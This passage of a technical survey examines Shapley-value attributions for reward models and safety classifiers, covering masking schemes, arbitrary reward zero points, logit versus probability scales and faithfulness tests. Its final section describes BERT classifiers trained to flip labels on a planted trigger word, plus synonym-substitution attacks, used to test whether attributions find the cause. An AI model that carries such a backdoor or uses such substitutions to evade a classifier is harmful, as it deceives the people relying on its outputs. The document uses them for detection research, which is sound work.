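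Now suppose that the 2-point penalty applies only when the main verb is missing. The phrase with the verb gets the entire 2 points and may move to the top of the ranking. This distortion seems likely for single words, because removing a verb usually damages a sentence more than removing an adjective.

### Early tests on classifiers

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of hiding tokens in text: deleting them, masking attention to them, replacing them with a mask token, replacing their embeddings with zeros, and averaging over substitutes from a language model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa on two tasks. The SNLI task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the SST-2 task was to judge whether a sentence from a film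 review is positive. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every method hid the same tokens, so the differences in accuracy should come from the methods.

Attention masking and the mask token did best. For RoBERTa on the film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than attention masking. The two methods differ only in the position numbers, so renumbering alone seems to cause a noticeable loss. For BERT on the same task, zeros were up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask token.

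Averaging over plausible substitutes was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. This is weak evidence against conditional Shapley, because accuracy is a doubtful test of whether a text is normal. If the language model replaces the hidden word "dull" in "a dull film" with "great", a good classifier will classify the new sentence as positive, and the test will count that as an error.

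Hase and colleagues accept that replacing words is what lowered a given trained model's confidence, but they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine training BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explaining its predictions by replacing each word with a mask token. The masked input is always the same lone token, which never appeared in the sentiment training, so its score depends largely on the model's starting point and the random seed. If the classifier gives "fine" a 70% chance of being positive, the word's attribution would be 0.6 with a seed that gives the mask token 10%, and −0.2 with a seed that gives it 90%.

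A year later, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) documented the problem in images. The researchers blacked out square patches of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Its predictions drifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", as if it were classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its changed predictions had little to do with the original content. A vision transformer, which treats an image as a set of patches, was much less affected when the researchers dropped the missing patches, and tended to keep its prediction or switch to a related one.

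To measure the effect on explanations, they also ran LIME with eight different colours for the missing regions and compared the most important regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. ResNet-50's explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. The transformer's agreed perfectly, but only because a dropped patch has no colour, so this agreement isn't evidence that dropping patches is right.

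Jain and colleagues say that words are easy to remove from text, unlike parts of an image. Their own solution for images suggests that removing words is more complicated, because the remaining patches keep their original positions, and the equivalent for text is attention masking rather than deletion. Even with masking, "I apples" no longer states a preference, whereas a photograph with a patch missing still shows most of the scene.

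### Whether a model can learn what absence means

Two papers from August 2026 disagree about mask tokens in large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mask can stand for missing information only if the model has trained with masks. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring hidden tokens. Its training hides anywhere from none to all of the tokens in a block of text, so the mask token comes to mean "no information at this position". Most chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Their text has no gaps during this training, and Madsen and colleagues say that zeros and padding tokens are off-distribution inputs for them.

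Madsen and colleagues base this argument on how the models learn, and don't test it by comparing masked scores from the two kinds of model. Their attribution method also falls slightly short of their own standard. They use integrated gradients with the mask's embedding as the baseline, and describe the path from there to the real token as one that the model was trained on, but training included only the two ends. Baseline Shapley uses only the ends, so it would fit their argument better.

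Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They say that a mask token removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". They hid words in multiple-choice questions to measure how the words interact in 50 language models, and whether the interactions change when the formatting changes, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS".

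Their appendix undermines this claim, because the tokens they used weren't trained as masks. They used the unknown-word token for Llama 2 and Mistral, a reserved token for Llama 3, and the end-of-text token for most of the Qwen models. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, they used a padding token meant for images. Qin and colleagues don't check whether any of the models treats its substitute token as missing information.

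They cite two theorems to support their method. The first states that the interactions exactly reproduce the model's score for every masked text. Like Shapley's theorem, it holds for any table of scores, however odd the texts. The second states that only a few interactions matter, but its proof assumes that the model performs well on masked inputs, which is the point in dispute.

Unreliable masked scores might even explain part of what they found. In its basic form, the interaction among a group of words S is

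$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

which is the same quantity as the coefficient c_R in the proof of Shapley's theorem. An interaction among four words combines 16 scores. If a formatting change moved each score by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, the interaction would move by 4σ, and an interaction among eight words would move by 16σ. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable, and concluded that language models represent complex patterns unstably. Noise in the masked scores would produce the same result. (They use a more elaborate version of the formula, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

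Madsen and colleagues have the better argument, though they haven't shown how large the errors are.

### Reward models built from chatbots

Most reward models start out as autoregressive language models, so they haven't learned a token that stands for missing text. An unused reserved token has an embedding that training has hardly changed, so its effect on the score is largely arbitrary. The end-of-text token has a learned meaning, but it marks the end of a text rather than a gap in it. In the experiment with null tokens described earlier, replacing tokens with the end-of-turn marker led to slightly worse training than dividing the credit equally.

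Deletion and attention masking are easier to defend because they add nothing to the text, but they still produce strange sentences. Beginnings are the one kind of incomplete text that an autoregressive model has seen extensively, because it was trained to predict what comes next. A response of 20 sentences has 1,048,576 coalitions, and only 21 of them are beginnings, counting the empty and full responses. Reading order is the only order of adding sentences in which every coalition is a beginning. Even beginnings may be unlike the finished responses on which the reward model was trained.

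A developer who built a reward model from a diffusion model would still have to mask responses during preference training. If trained only on complete responses, the model would have learned to handle masks when predicting words but not when predicting preferences. Hase and colleagues' example of single-word sentiment has the same flaw, since BERT learns to fill in masks before anyone trains it on sentiment. Safety classifiers based on BERT-like models also have this problem, although the accuracy results suggest that a mask token works better for them than zeros.

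### Correcting the scores afterwards

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the kind of model that developers turn into reward models. They replaced up to 90% of the words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS" and measured how much this changed how often the model gave each answer. They also compared several remedies, including dropping the tokens, attention masking and retraining.

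Their own remedy, MCal, corrects the model's output without changing the model. It multiplies the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a matrix and adds a constant to each. The matrix and constants are chosen so that the corrected answer to a masked question matches the model's answer to the full one. MCal works best with a separate correction for each fraction of missing words. Sridhar and colleagues report that it often did better than retraining across medical images, text and tables, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial. A single correction for all fractions typically did worse than retraining.

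Their measure can miss errors that cancel out. If masking changed half of the A answers to B and as many B answers to A, the frequencies would stay the same and the measured bias would be zero. They used only brain scans to test whether the correction improves LIME and SHAP explanations. For text, they give an example with GPT-4o-mini in which the correction raised the importance of "hematuria", a medically relevant symptom. They say experts still need to check this.

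A reward model gives the method less to work with, because it has only one output. With k units hidden, the corrected score would be

$$r' = w_k\,r + b_k$$

The constants b_k depend only on how many units are missing, so they change every unit's Shapley value by the same amount. They could restore the correct signs by removing the 2-point penalty for having any gap. The multipliers w_k can alter the ranking by giving some coalition sizes more influence, but they are the same whether the missing word is a verb or an adjective. Correcting the output would therefore leave most of the more harmful distortion in place.

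### Removing whole fields or sentences

Removing larger units avoids much of the broken grammar. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) explain language models that classify table rows written out as text. They point out that deleting single tokens can create false values. If a tokenizer splits "Age: 50" and the "5" is removed, the model reads "Age: 0" and may treat the person as a newborn instead of treating the age as missing. They therefore treat the label and its value as one unit and remove the whole field, leaving the surrounding instructions unchanged.

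The reasoning is sound, but Chaudhary and colleagues don't compare their results with token-level deletion, so they don't show how much the remedy helps. On data about income and heart disease, the model's confidence fell faster when they removed fields in order of attribution than when they removed them in random order. The attributions aren't true Shapley values. To calculate them, the researchers subtract the average score of the sampled coalitions without a field from the average with it, then rescale the results so that the lowest is zero and the total is one. No field can therefore have a negative attribution.

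Sentences are the natural equivalent in a chatbot's response. A response with two sentences missing often still reads like a response, and the reward model was probably trained on similar texts. Removing sentences works well for a list of independent tips but less well for a mathematical proof, where later steps refer to quantities whose definitions have been removed. An auditor who suspects a single word also needs to divide the sentence further. One compromise is to remove only phrases that a writer could have left out, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", so that every coalition keeps the words the grammar depends on.

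### Training with missing words

Hase and colleagues' preferred solution is to train the model on masked text as well. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 percentage points, and the differences between masking schemes almost disappeared. Accuracy on unmasked text fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets.

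The retraining also changed what the explanations seemed to show. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a random search was used to look for the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. Removing them lowered confidence by an average of 56 percentage points in the original models and 32 in the retrained ones. Much of the original drop may therefore have occurred because the masked text was unfamiliar to the models.

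But retraining produces a different model. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that if the masked inputs had been familiar, "we would be talking about a different model". If a company already uses a reward model to train its chatbot, attributions from a retrained copy don't explain the scores the chatbot received. The two models could agree closely on complete responses and still differ on masked ones, and most of each Shapley value comes from scores on masked ones. Madsen and colleagues warn that adding such constraints during fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees than including them from the start.

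A company could avoid this by training its reward model with masks from the start and using that model. The attributions would then explain the model in use, but they would measure something different. Keeping the original label on a masked response teaches the model to predict the full response's score from the visible text, so the attributions become conditional Shapley values.

In the earlier example of polite openings, "Happy to help!" would again get an attribution of 0.4, even if it doesn't affect the reward model's score for any complete response. Training with masks can make the scores of incomplete text reliable, but it also gives words credit for what they reveal about the hidden words.

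### Measuring agreement between masking schemes

To measure how much the choice of masking scheme matters, researchers could take one public reward model and calculate token attributions for the same responses under several schemes. Five would be enough: deletion, attention masking with the original positions, a padding token, a reserved token and an ellipsis. The prompt, chat formatting and closing token would stay visible throughout.

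Short responses make the cleanest test because their Shapley values can be computed exactly. A response of 12 tokens has 4,096 coalitions, so scoring 200 such responses under five schemes takes about 4.1 million calls to the reward model, all on very short texts. For each of the ten pairs of schemes, the researchers would report the rank correlation between the attributions (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), how often the signs match, and how far the top three tokens overlap. Two random sets of three tokens out of 12 share about 16% of their combined members on average, so the overlap must be well above that to show agreement.

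Longer responses would need random sampling, which itself causes disagreement. Yang (2026) found in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that Shapley rankings for text classifiers become less stable as the input gets longer. The researchers should therefore run each scheme twice with different random orders. The agreement between the two runs shows how much agreement to expect between different schemes.

Training a second copy of the reward model from another random seed would also help. If Hase and colleagues are right, the two copies should agree more on complete responses than on masked ones, and the gap should be widest for placeholders that never appeared in training.

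These schemes are all meant to represent absence, so they should give similar results, unlike "No, maybe" and "Yes, maybe", which are openly different comparisons. If the schemes' rankings agreed almost as well as repeated runs of one scheme, the choice of scheme would matter little to anyone who needs only the ranking. The rankings could still be wrong, since the reward model might penalise a missing verb under every scheme. If the rankings agreed poorly, we could learn little about the reward model from a list of a response's most important words unless we knew which masking scheme produced it.

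None of the studies discussed so far ran this test on a reward model, though another published study may have. The closest is Jain and colleagues' comparison of colours, which used images and LIME. The null-token experiment varied the placeholder in a reward model, but it compared the trained chatbots' accuracy rather than the token rankings.

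## What the arbitrary zero of a reward score does to attributions

A reward model's scores would have no meaningful zero even if the model could score any incomplete text reliably. People's preferences determine only how far apart the scores of two responses to the same prompt should be, not how high or low both scores should be. Some attributions depend on that overall level, which can change whether a word seems to have raised or lowered the score.

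### Adding a function of the prompt

Take any reward model r and any function c that depends only on the prompt x, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses A and B,

$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = \big[r(x,A)+c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,B)+c(x)\big] = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, r and r′ predict the same preferences and have the same training loss. The shift can vary from prompt to prompt, for example 5 for prompts about cooking and −40 for prompts that contain the word "please". *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason. It adds that reward models trained on labels for single texts, such as toxicity ratings, don't have this problem, because a shift would move the scores away from the labels.

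The scale of the scores is not arbitrary. A response that leads by one point has a predicted probability of 0.73 of being preferred. Doubling every score would raise that probability to 0.88, and one of the two values would fit the preference data worse than the other.

### Fixing the empty response at zero

If the prompt stays whole in every coalition, and the reward model scores every coalition, including the empty one, c(x) shifts all the scores by the same constant. This constant cancels in each marginal contribution, so the Shapley values don't change.

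*SCAR* instead sets v(∅) to 0, whatever the reward model would give a blank response. Now c changes every score except that one. In each order, the first unit to arrive gets c in extra credit and the later ones get nothing extra. Each of the n units comes first in 1/n of the orders, so

$$\phi'_i = \phi_i + \frac{c}{n}$$

Here is the effect on "I like apples" of subtracting 1.5 from the reward model's scores:

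| Token | Original value | After the shift, empty text scored | After the shift, v(∅) fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.317 | 0.317 | −0.183 |
| like | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.117 |
| apples | 1.167 | 1.167 | 0.667 |

In the last column, "I" seems to have lowered the score, and a tool that ranks tokens by absolute size would move it ahead of "like". Yet the two reward models give the same preference for every pair of responses. Longer responses have the same problem. With 200 tokens, the shift is −0.0075 per token, which is still large compared with the average of 0.0105 per token for a score of 2.1.

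The same formula applies when we set v(∅) to 0 for a single reward model. If the model would score a blank response v₀, each unit's reward is its Shapley value relative to a blank response plus v₀/n, an equal share of the blank response's score. For example, if a blank response scores −6 and the full response has 20 sentences, setting v(∅) to 0 lowers each sentence's reward by 0.3.

With the Owen values that *SCAR* uses, the constant doesn't always divide equally among the tokens. Suppose "I" and "like" form a group. "Apples" then comes first in half of the permitted orders, and each of the other two tokens comes first in a quarter. Subtracting 3 from the scores changes the Owen values from 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20 to −0.45, −0.15 and −0.30. The arbitrary constant has changed the signs and also moved "like" above "apples" in the ranking.

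The formula in *SCAR* also differs from what the SHAP library computes. The proof that the best policy stays the same requires the values to add up to r(x, y). But the library divides up the difference between r(x, y) and the score of the fully blanked response, and *SCAR* doesn't mention a correction. This would be harmless if every blank response to a prompt got the same score, but a long row of spaces might score −2 and a short one −1. With 80% of the reward coming from Shapley values, a long response would then receive 0.8 more in total than a short one with the same reward score.

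The zero also matters for the softmax that Koo and colleagues use, which reverses the credit when a response's score is negative. In "I like apples", "apples" gets the largest reward, 1.05, but subtracting 3 from every score turns this into the largest penalty, −0.45. This would matter less if negative scores always meant bad responses, but preference training alone doesn't ensure that.

### Attributions for the prompt

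An auditor might also want to know how the user's words affect the score, for example whether a reward model favours polite users. The prompt's words then become units too. Suppose the only two units are "please" in the prompt and "sure" in the response, and a second reward model subtracts 2 whenever the prompt contains "please":

| Units kept | First model | Added function of the prompt | Second model |
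|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| please | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| sure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Value of "please"** | **0.75** | **−2** | **−1.25** |
| **Value of "sure"** | **1.25** | **0** | **1.25** |

The same thing happens in general. The second model's game is the sum of the first model's game and the game for c, so by additivity each token's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two games. Response tokens never change c, so they are dummies in the game for c and get zero from it. Prompt tokens get the Shapley values of c, which can be anything because c can be any function of the prompt.

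Preference data therefore don't determine the attributions of prompt tokens. The values still describe the network correctly, but another network that fits the same preferences equally well could give "please" the opposite sign, so the sign isn't evidence about what people prefer.

The data can tell us how a word in the prompt changes the preference between two responses. To attribute that, keep both responses whole and let each coalition's score be the difference between them:

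$$v(S) = r(x_S, A) - r(x_S, B)$$

Here x_S is the prompt with only the units in S kept. The term c(x_S) appears in both scores, so it cancels in their difference, whatever its value. A positive value for "please" would mean that the word increases A's lead over B. Using a rival response as the baseline removes the constant from response attributions in the same way.

Attributions to response tokens can also be partly arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that rewarding something all the responses to a prompt have in common doesn't affect the training loss either. Suppose both responses in every training pair about bread mention flour. A reward model could give 3 points for the word "flour" without changing its loss, and the word's attribution would rise by 3. Unlike adding a function of the prompt, this would change some preferences, such as between a recipe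 with flour and one without, but the training data contain no such pair.

### Score levels in real reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much reward scores vary from prompt to prompt. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores, and differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for the rest. For the human ratings, the estimated share between prompts was −1%, effectively zero. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the scores still clustered strongly by original prompt, so much of the clustering must come from the responses, as in the flour example.

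These levels do carry some information about helpfulness, however. On the original HelpSteer dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other generated responses to the same prompt. This preserves the ranking within each prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

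The largest loss was for a reward model trained only on pairs, which doesn't require scores to be comparable across prompts. The model probably learned a common scale anyway, because qualities such as correctness separate good responses from bad ones both within a prompt and across prompts. Prompt attributions for such a model may therefore be informative, but someone would have to check this against ratings, because high accuracy on pairs doesn't imply it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without this target ranked pairs slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower.

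### Centring the scores

Developers can give the zero a meaning by centring the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues do this with a small penalty during training, which makes the loss for a pair

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,A)+r(x,B)\big)^2$$

where people chose A and η is a small positive number. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, moving them to 0.5 and −0.5 keeps the gap and removes the penalty. Zero then means roughly the midpoint between the chosen and rejected responses to that prompt.

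Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models, and the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless if each model has a different zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a centring term for a similar reason. It treats disagreement among several scoring layers as a sign of uncertainty, and without the term the layers' scores would drift apart by arbitrary amounts. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) centres the scores of a reward model for mathematical reasoning, which should score correct solutions high and flawed ones low. Zero should then fall between the two, like the zero of a classifier's logit.

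Many reward models probably have no such adjustment. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, lists the penalty as an option that is off by default. It also describes the simpler practice of subtracting the model's average score, which shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

Centring only partly helps with attributions. If v(∅) is the reward model's score for the empty response, moving the zero doesn't change response attributions. If v(∅) is fixed at 0, centring makes the total measure how far the response is above or below the midpoint for its prompt, but the individual values still include a share of the blank response's score. In the example with 20 sentences, a sentence that added 0.2 relative to a blank would get −0.1 even if the blank's score of −6 came from a perfectly centred model.

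The mismatch arises because the empty coalition stands for an average response while the other coalitions contain blanks. It mostly disappears if a language model fills the blanks, since the empty coalition is then an ordinary response and a centred model should score it near zero on average. For prompt tokens, the penalty controls the level only for the complete prompts in the training data, so once an auditor removes words from a prompt, the level could again be almost anything.

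### Logits and probabilities can reverse a ranking

A safety classifier's logit has a natural zero, at even odds of a violation, if it is the difference between two outputs. Some classifiers produce one raw number for "unsafe" and another for "safe". *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function to all of a classifier's raw outputs can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. Shapley values have the same weakness. Adding 5 to both numbers whenever a text contains "kill" raises the word's attribution for the raw "unsafe" number by 5 but leaves the probability unchanged. Here the added function can depend on the whole text, so it can change any token's attribution. It cancels if we explain the "unsafe" number minus the "safe" one, a difference that ShieldGemma's formula also takes between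 its two answers.

The choice between logits and probabilities remains. It can change more than the shares, as a prompt with three suspicious phrases, a, b and c, illustrates. The difference between the Shapley values of a and b depends on only four of the eight coalitions:

$$\phi_b - \phi_a = \tfrac12\big[v(b)-v(a)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(b,c)-v(a,c)\big]$$

| Phrases kept | Logit | Probability | Blocked at a threshold of 0.9 |
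|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.500 | No |
| b | −1 | 0.269 | No |
| a and c | 4 | 0.982 | Yes |
| b and c | 6 | 0.998 | Yes |
| **Lead of b over a** | **0.5** | **−0.108** | **0** |

On the logit scale, b's two-point advantage over a when c is present outweighs a's one-point advantage when c is absent. On the probability scale, b's advantage almost vanishes because both texts with c score close to 1. If we explain only the decision to block, coded as 1 or 0, the two phrases tie. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would break the tie in favour of a, because a alone would then be enough to block the prompt.

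*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) measured how often explanations of a model's logit, probability and decision disagree, using a simple model that adds two independent features to get the logit. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 and an average logit of 1, the logit and probability explanations disagreed about an attribution's sign in 10.7% of a million simulated cases and about the most important feature in 5.5%. The logit and decision explanations disagreed about these in 23.9% and 10.8% of cases, respectively. When the features varied very little, the logit and probability explanations nearly always agreed, because the probability curve is almost straight over a short range.

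Those sign reversals come from averaging over the possible values of absent features. With a single fixed baseline, a phrase that raises the logit of every coalition also raises every probability, so its attribution is positive on both scales, and only a phrase that raises some logits and lowers others can change sign.

SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* gives the most extreme example. In its made-up model, the logit rises by 1 when feature A is positive (half the time) and by 100 when feature B exceeds 1.5 (about 7% of the time). The average size of B's Shapley values is about 25 times that of A's on the logit scale, but less than half of A's on the probability scale. A logit of 100 gives almost the same probability as a logit of 10, so most of B's effect disappears on the probability scale.

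*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining logits because many models add up evidence in logits, while probabilities don't add up naturally. This argument is good for logistic regression but weaker for a large language model, whose logit can depend on complicated interactions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also considers logits natural, but finds probabilities useful for communicating results. It rescales the logit attributions to get the probability attributions. This keeps their proportions, so the results differ from the Shapley values of the probability game. For the two suspicious phrases with logit values of 2 and 4, rescaling gives 0.29 and 0.58, while the Shapley values of the probability game are 0.24 and 0.62.

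Anyone who fills gaps with several sampled texts must also choose whether to average the logits directly or average the probabilities and convert the result back to a logit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of two equally likely logits, 0 and 4. The first method gives 2 and the second gives 1.05. Both results are on the logit scale, but the two methods define different games.

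### Explaining a decision to block

Kumar and Chandran advise explaining whichever output people use. That is the score for a reward model in RLHF, but it would be the decision for a safety classifier that blocks everything above a threshold.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) supports this with an example. A system acts when a score reaches 1, and the case scores 22. One of its three features gets the largest SHAP value for the score but never affects the decision, because it raises the score only when another feature has already brought the score to 1. A score of A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ behaves this way. Relative to a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10 for the score, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the decision.

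Decision attributions are also easy to interpret when the baseline is allowed, the full prompt is blocked and no phrase lowers the score. In each order of adding the phrases, exactly one phrase pushes the prompt over the threshold, and a phrase's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it does so. Neither the logit nor the probability scale takes the threshold into account. Probabilities are most sensitive to changes in the logit when they are near 0.5, which may be far from a threshold of 0.9 or 0.99.

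However, decisions discard a lot of information. They treat a prompt just over the threshold like one far above it, and a tiny change in one coalition's score can move a whole point of credit. Estimates also need more samples, since each order gives a phrase either all the credit or none. With 100 random orders, a phrase whose true value is 0.2 has a standard error of 0.04. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* adds that even decision attributions don't fully capture how features affect decisions. In the example, the two values of 0.5 don't show that either feature alone is enough.

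The decision is still the best scale for finding which phrases caused a single prompt to be blocked. Logits are better for comparing two versions of a classifier or finding out how close a prompt came to being allowed, because they keep the distance from the threshold.

Logit attributions can also account for the threshold through the choice of baseline. Lenders face a similar problem when they have to explain why they refused credit. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official guidance on the US rules says one acceptable method is to compare the applicant with others who scored at or slightly above the passing score. An auditor could likewise compare a blocked prompt with similar prompts that the classifier only just allowed, and divide up the difference in logits.

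The attributions still depend on the choice of comparison. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, one refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency contributed most to the gap when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, but the heavy use of credit contributed most when the comparison was with those whose payment histories were more like the applicant's own.

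## Whether attributions recover known causes of a score

The choice of baseline, masking scheme and scale would matter less if attributions still pointed to the words that caused a score. Checking this requires cases where the cause is known. The training gains in *SCAR* don't provide this check, because a chatbot can learn from rewards that are only roughly in the right places.

### Deletion and insertion tests

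Deletion and insertion tests are the most common, but they don't use known causes. A deletion test removes units in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and records how quickly the score falls. An insertion test starts with an empty text, adds the units back in the same order, and records how quickly the score rises. Both tests require the reward model to score incomplete text, so whoever runs them has to choose a masking scheme, and that choice favours attributions made with the same scheme.

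"I like apples" is a simple example. With a mask token, "apples" had the highest Shapley value. With deletion, which lowered the score of "I apples" from 1.3 to 0.1, "like" had the highest. Here are the scores as a deletion test removes the tokens one by one:

| Masking scheme used in the test | Attributions made with a mask token ("apples" goes first) | Attributions made with deletion ("like" goes first) |
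|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 2.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 2.1, 1.3, 0.3, 0 |
| Deletion | 2.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 2.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0 |

The score should fall as fast as possible, so each set of attributions wins the test that uses its own masking scheme.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in images. They ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods for one image classifier, and the methods' ranking depended on what replaced the removed pixels. They also proved that this happens with a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so methods that calculate this product do best. Adding random noise ξ to the feature changes the output by wᵢξ, which doesn't depend on xᵢ, so methods based on the weights alone do best.

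Rankings in the insertion test were more stable, but perhaps because of a flaw in the test. It starts from a completely blanked image, and 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike normal ones. Picard and colleagues think methods score well mostly by making the image look normal again in a few steps.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) runs the test with several replacements, which at least shows how much the results vary. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that such tests can be unfair because they remove different amounts of information for different methods, and it proposes a correction.

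Work on safety classifiers relies on these tests too. Islam and Surdeanu masked the three words in each prompt that their own classifier rated most unsafe. On one dataset, the F1 score of the smaller of their two main models, which combines precision and recall, fell from 86.5% to 40.4%. They concluded that the explanations were faithful. The drop shows that the classifier reacts when those words are masked, but they didn't test masking three random words, so we don't know how much of the drop came from masking alone.

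*EnsembleSHAP* explains an ensemble that classifies many copies of a text, each with most of its words masked, and takes a vote. A word's attribution depends on how often the copies that contain it vote for the winning label. When the researchers removed the 20% of words with the highest attributions from film reviews, the ensemble's label changed for 74.5% of the reviews, compared with 33% when they chose the words by Shapley value. But their method uses the same kind of votes that decide the label, and they calculated the Shapley values for a single classifier instead of the ensemble.

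### Labels for unsafe words

Islam and Surdeanu also compared attributions with word labels that didn't depend on any masking scheme. To make the labels, they asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, in a second question, why it was unsafe, so one question always had a false premise. They kept the labels only if GPT-4o-mini gave the correct verdict both times, and used only the words it listed in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, it listed "hack" and "steal personal data" both times but "account" only once, so "account" counted as safe. This gave them labels for about two thirds of the prompts in two datasets and 86% in the third.

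They then applied SHAP and LIME to an ordinary classifier to mark unsafe words, with a threshold tuned on separate labels. The table gives F1 scores for the larger models, each tested on the dataset it was trained for. Precision is the share of marked words that are labelled unsafe, and recall is the share of words labelled unsafe that the method marks.

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
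|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7% | 33.4% | 17.7% |
| SHAP | 45.9% | 39.9% | 21.5% |
| Model trained only to label words | 69.5% | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Islam and Surdeanu's classifier | 79.6% | 75.8% | 66.0% |

The last two rows are an unfair comparison for SHAP's seemingly poor results. Those models were trained on thousands of labels made in the same way as the test labels, so they could learn GPT-4o-mini's labeling patterns, such as marking "kill" but not "someone". SHAP used the labels only to set a threshold.

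The labels also record which words GPT-4o-mini labeled unsafe, and these may not be the words that affect the classifier's output. A badly trained classifier might block prompts because they begin with "Tell me how to", which is the kind of mistake an auditor would most want to find. A correct attribution would then mark those four words, and the test would count all of them as errors.

The labels also match human judgment only roughly. One expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44 to 0.55). Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends. A low F1 score is also hard to interpret without knowing how common unsafe words are. If a fifth of the words were labeled unsafe, marking every word as unsafe would give an F1 of 33%.

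The comparison between SHAP and LIME is fairer, since neither method learned anything from the labels except the threshold. SHAP did better in 16 of the 18 combinations of model size, training data and test data. This is some evidence for SHAP, although the two methods also hid words differently.

### Finding planted and replaced words

The tests in *EnsembleSHAP* come closer to known causes. The researchers trained BERT classifiers to change their answer when a meaningless word appeared, then put the word into test texts three times. In other texts, they replaced words with synonyms until the label changed. They kept only texts where the manipulation had worked, and checked how many of the planted or replaced words were among the ten with the highest attributions:

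| Method | Planted, short reviews | Planted, long reviews | Planted, news | Replaced, short reviews | Replaced, long reviews | Replaced, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 98.7% | 60.8% | 93.6% | 86.4% | 24.3% | 52.3% |
| LIME | 49.8% | 8.8% | 27.6% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 26.2% |
| *EnsembleSHAP* | 100% | 93.2% | 98.3% | 84.2% | 29.4% | 52.9% |

Shapley values found nearly all the planted words in the short reviews and news items. The short reviews had only about 21 words, so ten random words would have included more than 40% of the planted ones. Shapley values still did far better than chance at 98.7%, while LIME, at 49.8%, was not far above it.

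The weaker result for long reviews may come from too little computation. Each text had a limit of about 1,000 calls to the classifier, which is enough for almost 50 random orders of a 21-word review but only about five of a 200-word one. The estimates for long reviews must therefore have been noisy.

Replaced words are a less reliable standard than planted ones, because some replacements may have contributed little to the change of label and some original words may have contributed a lot. The researchers also changed an average of about 14 words per long review, so a list of ten words often couldn't include them all.

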